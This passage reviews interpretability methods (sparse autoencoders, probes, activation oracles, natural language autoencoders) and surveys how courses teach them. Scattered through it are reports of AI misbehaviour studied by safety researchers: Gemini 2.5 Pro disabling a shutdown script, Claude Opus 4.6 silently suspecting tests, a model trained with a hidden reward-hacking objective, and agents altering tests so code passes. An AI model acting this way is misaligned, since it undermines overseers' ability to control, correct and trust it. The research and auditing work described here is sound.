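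Marks is right that an excellent SAE could still give poor results with one or 20 latents, so those results don't show that the SAE decomposes activations badly. But this argument does not cover the last row of the DeepMind table, where the probe read the SAE's whole reconstruction rather than a few latents. A perfect SAE would reconstruct the activation exactly, and the probe would lose nothing. The probe's score on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048, so the SAE had discarded information that mattered for this task.

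Nanda's reply supports a decision about how to spend research time. If a tool were a large step forward, it should have clearly beaten simple methods in some cases after several years of work. In the reply, he does not identify what is wrong with SAEs or whether better training could fix it. Marks added that some of the failures reflect on interpretability in general more than on SAEs. For instance, when semantic search matches an SAE in an auditing game, the task may not have required looking inside the model.

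Despite their other disagreements, Marks agreed with one of the DeepMind researchers that SAEs are a form of unsupervised learning, similar to clustering, that helps researchers make partial sense of activations but will not find the model's "true" directions. Marks said that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts should now change their minds.

### Where SAEs keep an advantage

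SAEs are most useful when researchers don't know what to look for. A researcher with only a strange transcript has no labels to train a probe, but can still look through the active latents. By late 2025, Nanda's team had credited SAEs with several discoveries of this type, including evidence that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place. The team concluded that SAEs are powerful for discovery without labels, but that building a dataset works better once researchers have a clear thing to study.

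The team drew a wider lesson and adopted an approach it called pragmatic interpretability, giving up on reverse-engineering whole networks as its main aim. Under this approach, researchers start from a problem that matters for safety and choose a measurable task that stands in for it. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering, and move to complicated ones only if those fail. The team regretted devoting much of 2024 to improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, because nobody knew what a better score would make possible.

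In an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, researchers explained an apparent case of resistance to human control without needing a tool that reads activations. While solving a series of problems in a test environment, the model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

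Some researchers objected that deep discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity and that nobody can name their practical use in advance. The team agreed that part of the field should work that way. SAE development has also continued. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE, in June.

### How activation oracles work

Users of an SAE have to interpret its numbered latents. An activation oracle, a language model that receives another model's activations as part of its prompt, avoids this step by answering questions about those activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) extended LatentQA, an earlier method that others had trained and tested only on narrow tasks.

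The oracle starts as a copy of the model that it will read. To ask it a question, one takes these steps:

1. Run the target model on a text and save one or more activations.
2. Give the oracle a prompt with the layer number, one placeholder token per activation, and a question such as "Is this statement true?"
3. After the oracle's second layer, add each saved activation v to the vector h at its placeholder, rescaled to the same length as h.

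In symbols, the third step is

h′ = h + ‖h‖·v/‖v‖

If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the program shrinks v to length 10 before adding it. This lets the oracle accept activations from different layers and differences between two activations without separate tuning.

The training data contained about a million examples of three kinds. Some asked about instructions that the target model had received, some were yes-or-no classification questions, and the largest group asked for the words just before or after the activation. These last examples need no labels, so any text can supply them. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

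Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier activation-based method. On another task, finding a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier activation-based method scored 52%. Across four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat every earlier activation-based method, and on three they matched or beat every other method.

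The secret words were only in the models' weights, and the hidden instructions appeared in the prompts only in encoded form, so the oracle could not have copied either from the text. But each target model was the oracle's starting model with one or a few narrow changes. The oracles also guessed when they had little information, because their training had not taught them to express doubt. Karvonen and colleagues noted that simple prompting detected hallucinations well in practice, without an oracle.

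### Vague answers and text inversion

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested the published oracles on ordinary reasoning by Qwen3-32B. It found that 49.4% of the answers were too generic to be wrong, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations." Others were specific but clearly wrong, including one that described Qwen as considering how many eggs two hens had laid when it was working on a puzzle about melting ice cubes.

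Correct answers can also mislead, because of a problem called text inversion. Most of an oracle's training is recovering nearby words from activations. If the text just mentioned modular arithmetic and the oracle answers that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic, the oracle may only have recovered the words and made a reasonable guess. Any language model could make the same guess by reading the text.

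To rule this out, Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen puzzles in two versions, one complete and one missing a key fact. They forced the same words into both responses and took the activations at those words, so the surrounding context and the model's state still differed. The oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases. It also classified 59% of the complete puzzles as missing information.

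The scoring method may explain some of the other poor results. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On one sycophancy test, this gave an accuracy of 0.50, which is chance. But the oracle assigned a higher probability to "Yes" when "Yes" was correct, and its AUROC was 0.83. Scoring may not explain the whole failure, since Jakkli and colleagues also measured AUROC on a sycophancy test and got 0.60 at best, though with only 20 prompts.

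Bauer and colleagues also found that a simple filter reduces hallucination. They asked each question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. On the secret-word task, 46.6% of single answers were correct. The filter kept answers for only 19.4% of the items, but 94.3% of those were correct. For 1,000 questions, the filter would give about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, instead of 466 right and 534 wrong.

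They also improved the training, mainly with better questions about the model's own reasoning, which made the oracles' answers more specific. But when they trained oracles further on particular detection tasks, the oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. An oracle is therefore a poor substitute for a probe when labels exist. Bauer and colleagues recommend oracles for complicated, open-ended questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning.

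### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle needs a question, and the question may suggest an answer. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA), published in May 2026, needs none. Like an SAE, it compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but its code is a short passage of English instead of a list of latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two language models, both of which start as copies of the target. One, the verbaliser, turns the activation h into a text z. The other, the reconstructor, turns z back into an activation ĥ. Training minimises

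‖h − ĥ‖²

averaged over many activations, each rescaled to length 1.

Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the process began with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and wrote what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries. At this stage, explained variance was typically 0.3 to 0.4.

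In the second stage, which needs no summaries, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each one. Reinforcement learning makes the descriptions with the smallest errors more likely, while the reconstructor trains on the same pairs of descriptions and activations. A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its starting point, to prevent the descriptions from becoming a code that only the reconstructor can decode. There was little sign of such a code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced explained variance only slightly. The finished NLAs reached an explained variance of 0.6 to 0.8.

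Anthropic used NLAs in its safety checks of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model was representing the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English, paired with answers still in the original language. To find this with an oracle, they would have had to ask it the right question, which is hard to think of.

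NLAs also detected signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if the NLA's description of any of them referred to an evaluation. They counted 4% of responses from real coding sessions and more than 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its output. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. It is only a relative measure because the choice of 50 tokens is arbitrary. In one test, the descriptions showed less awareness than the model's output did, because the random tokens mostly missed the passage where the model stated its suspicion.

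The most direct comparison with SAEs used an earlier Anthropic model whose hidden objective is to exploit biases in reward models. AI agents investigated it with different sets of tools. Agents with an NLA could identify the cause without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help in any setup. Both tools had been trained on generic text, but the NLA had started as a copy of the audited model, which gave it indirect information about the documents behind the objective. This advantage is legitimate, since an auditor with the model's weights could do the same, but it helps explain why the NLA did better. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained those documents, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

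### False details in NLA descriptions

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

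*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Yet the descriptions were informative enough that another language model, which saw only the description, could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

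The training naturally produces these false claims. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can identify an activation while describing it wrongly. If a text concerns the Joseon dynasty, a description that names the wrong Joseon king still helps the reconstructor locate the right region of activation space. A low reconstruction error therefore shows that a description is distinctive, but its accuracy needs a separate check.

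The figures from Lek and colleagues probably overstate how often NLAs are wrong about the model itself, because a description can be correct about the model's plans even when the source text doesn't support it. Claims about plans are the most valuable ones an NLA can make, but also the hardest to check. In one of Anthropic's examples, Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyme, and the description correctly mentioned "rabbit", a word that had not yet appeared. When the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two reconstructions, it switched to rhymes such as "mouse" about half the time.

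It is unclear whether more training makes false claims more common. Anthropic found a roughly constant rate, while Lek and colleagues saw it rise with reconstruction quality in three open models. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that longer training can also make NLAs less useful. In their NLAs for Qwen3-8B, every test score improved over the first 100 steps, but some then declined. One of these measured how often the descriptions revealed the method behind an unexplained answer to a mathematics problem. A short final training phase that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions substantially more accurate.

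Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether NLAs reveal things that a model cannot report. Qwen guessed the native language of an essay's author, or the period of a book, more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better still from the text alone. An auditor therefore has a reason to use the NLA to find out what Qwen has detected about an author, but would do better to ask a stronger model about the author directly. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a 2026 study in which NLAs and several other activation-based tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

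The compute they require also limits NLAs. The second stage of training for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took 16 GPUs a day and a half. Each description requires generating about 500 tokens, so covering a long transcript is impractical, while a linear probe can score every token with almost no compute.

### Which method to try first

For most tasks, the simplest method that has worked in comparisons is the one to try first. A more elaborate method is worth using only if it beats that baseline on data that wasn't used to choose it.

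| Task | Method to try first | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a known concept, with labelled examples | Linear probe, fitted by logistic regression | A classifier that sees only the text |
| Detect it on new kinds of text | Linear probes fitted by logistic regression and by difference of means | A language model that reads the text |
| Detect something in a few words of a long text | Attention probe | Last-token and average probes |
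| Find accidental cues or wrong labels in a dataset | SAE latents that differ most between the classes | A linear probe run over unrelated text |
| Make a model write about a topic or in a style | Prompting | The same model without the added instruction |
| Change an internal state that prompts do not reach | Steering with a difference of means | Random directions that disrupt the text equally |
| Explain one strange response | Reading the written reasoning, then editing the prompt | The original prompt, run several times |
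| Find unexpected concepts without labels | SAE latents, or an NLA on selected tokens | Semantic search, or a strong language model that reads the transcript |
| Answer an open question about an activation | Activation oracle, keeping only answers that recur | The same oracle without the activation, and a language model that reads the text |

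## What introductory courses teach

Newcomers can learn both methods from free coding exercises, discussion courses or university syllabuses. In 2026, more public syllabuses gave prominence to probes than to SAEs. However, only two programmes have older versions for comparison, so there is little evidence of a general shift away from SAEs. The public outlines leave out several of the tests that did most to reveal the methods' weaknesses.

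### ARENA's coding exercises

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four- to five-week bootcamp created by Callum McDougall. Kaieda (2026) reports in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* that it had run eight times by August 2026 and that all its exercises are free online. Learners fill in missing code in a notebook and compare their results with worked solutions.

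In 2024, the SAE exercises formed one very long set. Learners first trained SAEs on toy models with known features. In the longest part, they loaded published SAEs with SAELens, rebuilt the components of a latent's dashboard, and practised finding latents for a given behaviour. They then traced how latents in one layer affect latents in another. The last part covered training SAEs on real models, from a one-layer model trained on children's stories to Gemma 2B.

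McDougall announced a large revision in February 2026. It added a unit on linear probes, in which learners replicate *The Geometry of Truth* and Apollo Research's deception probes, then build attention probes. It also split the SAE set into two halves, one on using individual SAEs and one on circuits. The circuits half includes attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how latents influence each other and the output. Other new units cover activation oracles and persona vectors.

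According to Kaieda's list, the interpretability chapter had 12 sets by August. Probes came third, SAEs fifth, SAE circuits eighth, and the toy-model exercises last. SAEs had moved down the order but still appeared in the titles of three sets, compared with one for probes.

McDougall's method for writing exercises affects which failures learners see. McDougall starts from working code where possible, such as Anthropic's notebook for the toy models or Neel Nanda's SAE demonstration, then replicates the main results, often over one intense weekend, and writes explanations of anything confusing along the way. McDougall then turns the code into a series of small tasks and the sticking points into hints. Each section should end in a satisfying plot or model output. This motivates learners, but it favours results that replicate cleanly.

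The 2026 revision partly corrects for this. One unit covers emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely. Learners get a failed steering experiment and have to work out what went wrong inside the model. McDougall includes such exercises because AI agents are good at writing a first version of an experiment but may later change the tests so that their code passes.

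*Linear Probes*, an unofficial companion to the probe unit, describes four steps. Learners plot true and false statements, find the layers where the two separate best, test the direction on other datasets, and add it to the activations to see whether the model's answer changes. To detect deception, they apply a probe only to the tokens of the assistant's reply. To detect high-stakes requests, they apply an attention probe to the whole request. The companion warns that a truth probe may detect likelihood instead, that a deception probe may detect tone or morality, and that averaging over a long reply can hide a short lie.

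The companion treats a change in the answer as the strongest evidence that the model uses a direction. Given Marks and Tegmark's result with text that contained no facts, learners should also try directions unrelated to truth.

Kaieda's experience suggests that programming takes up much of a beginner's attention. Kaieda struggled mostly with tracking the shapes of multi-dimensional arrays, not with the mathematics. Kaieda also planned an article on how an SAE can reach a reconstruction loss of 0.0000 without being interpretable, so some learners discover the limits of the standard measures on their own.

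### BlueDot Impact's reading lists

BlueDot Impact runs free online courses and says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. The three public versions of its interpretability unit show that it added SAEs to the main reading and later removed most of the material on them.

The main resources in the 2023 version of BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6*, on interpretability, included Alain and Bengio's paper on probes and *Toy Models of Superposition*. Participants had to be able to explain how probes work. The unit did not cover SAEs.

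A later version, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6* on mechanistic interpretability, dates from May 2024 or later, because it lists *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Its main resources included "Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity", an accessible explanation of Anthropic's first SAE results. Anthropic's own SAE papers and *Inference-Time Intervention* were optional. None of the main resources was specifically about probes.

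The current course, BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. For each unit, participants read and write for two to three hours, then discuss the material for two hours in a group of about eight. The main resources for Unit 4's session on interpretability in practice include an explainer on probing classifiers and the work on hallucination probes. *Scaling Monosemanticity* is optional.

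The main resources still cover SAEs through Anthropic's auditing game. Participants see an SAE used on a safety problem, but the session has no main resource on how SAEs work.

### A reading group and a guide for researchers

MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, takes a similar approach. Its *Week 6* is about detecting deceptive AI. Participants learn what linear probes, attribution graphs and natural language autoencoders can reveal about a model, and have to give the best case for and against relying on interpretability to detect deception. Recommended reading includes Anthropic's work on probes for sleeper agents and Google DeepMind's paper on why deception detectors are hard to evaluate. *Toy Models of Superposition* and Anthropic's two large SAE papers are listed under further reading, the lowest of three levels.

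Neel Nanda's guide for new researchers, last updated in September 2025, gives SAEs a more central place. It lists four essential techniques: activation patching, linear probes, SAEs, and examining the texts that most activate a unit. Learners should be able to write code that uses an SAE, but don't need to train one. Steering vectors are only "nice to have", though the guide includes an exercise on them. A language model writes 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, and the learner uses the difference between their mean activations as a steering vector. A language model then rates how happy the steered text is.

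Nanda's guide advises spending at most a month on the basics before starting projects of one to five days. It describes small improvements to SAEs as the end of a fad, but recommends using SAEs to explore something unexplained. SAEs are therefore a standard tool for beginners to learn, but not a promising research topic.

### University courses

Northeastern University (2026) taught a course in which computer scientists and PhD students from other fields studied how models represent concepts such as legal precedent. One week covered steering and another covered probes. The course's *Week 0* lists SAEs among the core techniques, but the schedule has no separate week for them.

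Students instead learn about SAEs in the steering week. In Northeastern University's *Week 2*, they search Neuronpedia for latents related to humour, inspect them, and steer with them at several strengths. According to the page, they don't need to understand how SAEs are trained. They then write 10 to 20 pairs of contrasting prompts for their own concept, compute a difference of means, and compare its effect with that of three to five SAE latents. They have to explain which method works better and look for side effects. The exercise is a small version of the comparison in AxBench.

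The lesson's explanation of superposition has a mistake. It gives three features in a plane the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and calls them "nearly orthogonal if sparse". The third direction is at 45 degrees to each of the other two. Sparsity makes interference less frequent but doesn't change these angles.

The strengths in the exercise, from 0.5 to 5, also mean different things in different models. If the direction has length 1, a strength of 5 is about 14% of the typical activation length that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured in Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.6% of the length in Gemma 2 2B. Students using Gemma could easily conclude that a good latent has no effect.

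In the probe week, Northeastern's *Tutorial* has students train a probe on one concept, such as past tense, and check that it does no better than chance on another, such as negation. Students also train a probe on random labels and treat high accuracy as a sign of overfitting. This check works only if accuracy is measured on held-out examples, because even a sound probe can fit random labels in its training data.

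Stanford first offered CS 221M in spring 2026 and received more than 200 applications. The course description mentions SAEs, but they have no lecture of their own, while probing and steering have one each. Three quarters of the grade depends on reproducing a key figure from a published paper, according to the *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus*. Students pass by replicating the figure and explaining it clearly, so they don't have to test whether a simpler method would produce the same result.

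The lectures cover two failures particularly well. Stanford's *Probes* uses the example of a professor who wants more students to pass an exam. Students who pass tend to have higher grades and to have handed in more assignments, and the two are correlated. Logistic regression may still separate the groups best by giving grades a positive weight and assignments a negative one. Taken as advice, this would mean raising grades while handing in less work. The difference of means avoids this recommendation, but it is also only a correlation, so it doesn't prove that either change would help.

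The other failure concerns switching part of a network off. Stanford's *Interventions* describes a tiny network that finds the larger of two whole numbers, x and y:

A = ReLU(x − y), B = ReLU(y − x)

output = ReLU(y − 100A) + ReLU(x − 100B)

For x = 3 and y = 5, A is 0 and B is 2. The first term of the output is 5 and the second is 0, so the network outputs 5. If a researcher sets B to zero to "remove" it, the second term becomes 3 and the network outputs 8, which is neither number. Zero is not a neutral value for B here, because A and B are both zero only when the two numbers are equal.

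Copying A and B from a run on another input is more informative. When x = 8 and y = 2, A is 6 and B is 0. Copying these values into the first run changes its output from 5 to 3, which shows that A and B determine which of the two numbers the network outputs. SAE latents are usually zero, so switching one off is less likely to cause this problem, but it can still create a combination of latents that no real text produces.

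UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026), a reading group, gave more space to SAEs, with one week on them and two on steering and behavioural directions. It had no week named for linear probes, though it covered a related method for finding truth without labels. The only reading for the SAE week was Bricken and colleagues' 2023 paper. Participants had read Nanda's case for pragmatic interpretability two months earlier, but the schedule didn't include a later test of SAEs against simpler methods.

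In *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models*, Carcassi (2025) planned a four-week course in Amsterdam with SAEs among its main tools. Each group of students would apply a different existing library, such as one for SAEs, to the same small model. The model would come from a simple environment such as a maze, so students would have some idea of what it might represent. The groups would then compare their findings at a fair, where they could see whether an SAE finds what other methods find.

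### Whether SAEs have moved to the edge

| Course | Date | Probes | SAEs | Steering | Failures in the outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | 2024 | No separate unit | One long set, including training | Set on function vectors | Dead latents |
| ARENA | 2026 | Unit on truth and deception | Two sets, plus toy models | Function vectors and persona vectors | Misleading probe cues, failed steering |
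| BlueDot Impact | 2023 | Main reading | None | None | General strengths and weaknesses |
| BlueDot Impact | 2024 or later | No main resource | Explainer in main reading | Optional | Critique of interpretability's usefulness |
| BlueDot Impact | Current | Two main resources | One optional paper, plus the auditing game | None listed | Not stated |
| Nanda's guide | 2025 | Essential | Essential to use, not to train | Nice to have | Untested hypotheses |
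| MAIA | 2026 | Learning objective | Further reading | Further reading | Unreliable deception tests |
| Northeastern University | 2026 | One week | Part of the steering week | One week | Overfitting, unintended cues, side effects |
| Stanford | 2026 | One lecture | No separate lecture | One lecture | Poor steering directions, misleading ablation |
| UC Berkeley | 2026 | No separate week | One week | Two weeks | Deceptive explanations |

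Of the six current courses in the table (excluding Nanda's guide), five make probes a main topic, and two, ARENA and UC Berkeley, have a separate session on SAEs. This supports the view that probes are now more central than SAEs, but it doesn't show whether the emphasis has changed, because four of the six courses have no earlier version in the table.

In the clearest case, BlueDot Impact went from teaching probes to SAEs and back to probes, which looks more like a temporary rise in interest in SAEs than a steady decline. The evidence from ARENA is mixed, because its SAE exercises moved down the order but still take up more sets than its probe exercises. Even if both programmes had clearly moved towards probes, this would happen by chance a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to move in either direction.

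New teaching material on SAEs also continues to appear. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explained to beginners how to train SAEs and steer with them. A February lecture, *Interpretability* (Minneker, 2026), listed applying SAEs as an objective. Northeastern University's *Actionable Interpretability*, a seminar separate from the course above, assigned a paper on whether SAEs can reveal racial bias in healthcare models.

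Some SAE teaching also now appears under other names. ARENA and MAIA both cover attribution graphs, which commonly use the latents of transcoders, close relatives of SAEs. Counting only sessions with "sparse autoencoder" in the title therefore exaggerates the subject's decline. The best-supported change is only that several courses now teach learners to use a published SAE without training one.

### Failures the outlines leave out

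The public outlines mostly list topics and readings, so teachers may cover more in class. Even so, several failures with strong evidence behind them are missing:

- **Missed cases.** Northeastern's students look at texts that do not activate a latent, but the exercise doesn't ask them to collect jokes independently and count how many the latent misses.
- **Luck in a large dictionary.** Students choose the best of thousands of latents without checking how good the best one would look if the labels were random.
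- **Simple competitors.** AxBench and the test of SAE probes on 113 datasets are absent from the public reading lists of BlueDot Impact, Northeastern and UC Berkeley. A classifier that sees only the words is also missing from the outlines.
- **Random directions.** Steering exercises compare the output with unsteered text, which cannot show whether another push of the same size would have had a similar effect.
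- **Rare events.** None of the outlines includes calculating how many alarms would be false when the concept is uncommon.

Introductory courses also leave out SAEs trained on randomly initialized transformers and latents that change with the random seed. Testing these properly would require more SAEs than a beginner can train in an afternoon.

### A two-hour exercise

A learner who can run a model in a notebook could test the five failures above by extending Nanda's happiness exercise. Gemma 2 2B and a layer 12 Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents are suitable because SAELens can load the SAE and Neuronpedia has pages for its latents.

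The learner first asks a language model for 100 pairs of short sentences that differ only in mood, such as "She opened the letter and laughed" and "She opened the letter and wept", and checks them by hand. The learner uses 60 pairs for training and 40 for testing. One extra test set contains French translations of 20 of the test pairs. Another contains 40 sentences with negations, such as "Nobody at the party was happy", labelled by their meaning.

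| Minutes | Task | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Write and check the sentences | None |
| 15 | Save the layer 12 activations and the SAE's code, averaged over each sentence | Published L0 and reconstruction error |
| 20 | Fit a logistic regression and a difference of means | Word counts, and the same probes on shuffled labels |
| 20 | Find the latent that best separates the training sentences | The best latent for shuffled labels |
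| 30 | Steer with both probe directions and the latent's decoder direction | 19 random directions |
| 15 | Estimate false alarms and write up the results | A collection with 1% happy texts |

For a fair comparison, the probes and the latent should use the same tokens. The averages should exclude the first token. The learner then measures AUROC on all three test sets. A word-count baseline may match the probe on the ordinary test sentences, but the negated and French sentences are a harder test.

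Shuffling the labels shows how high a latent can score by luck. With 60 happy and 60 sad sentences, the AUROC of a score unrelated to the labels varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.053. The best of 16,384 independent scores would typically be about four standard deviations above average, at 0.71. The real figure should be lower, because most latents are zero on nearly every sentence and can't separate happy from sad even by luck. On the test sentences, the AUROC of a latent chosen this way should fall back to around 0.5.

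Before testing the latent chosen with the real labels, the learner should write down what its Neuronpedia description predicts. The learner should then count how many of the 40 happy test sentences activate it anywhere, and how many of the 40 sad ones. These counts give the latent's precision and recall, and reading the missed sentences may show why it misses them.

For steering, the learner rescales every direction to length 1 and tries strengths of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the average activation length. The learner needs only five neutral prompts, such as "Yesterday I went to", to choose the highest strength at which all three candidate directions still produce fluent text, and then tests the directions at that strength on five new prompts. A language model rates each continuation for happiness and fluency without being told which direction produced it.

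The learner tests the 19 random directions at the same strength and on the same five new prompts. A direction with no special effect would outscore all 19 only one time in 20, compared with one time in four if there were only three random directions. If the text stays more fluent with the random directions than with the candidates, the learner should increase the strength of the random directions until fluency matches. This part requires about 175 short continuations in total, plus any repeats.

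The false alarm calculation shows that a small test cannot rule out a large number of false alarms. Even if the probe flags none of the 40 sad test sentences, its actual false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. In a collection of 10,000 texts of which 100 are happy, that rate would produce about 700 false alarms and at most 100 correct detections.

A learner with time left can repeat the search in a wider SAE for the same layer and check whether its best latent has a similar direction and misses the same sentences.
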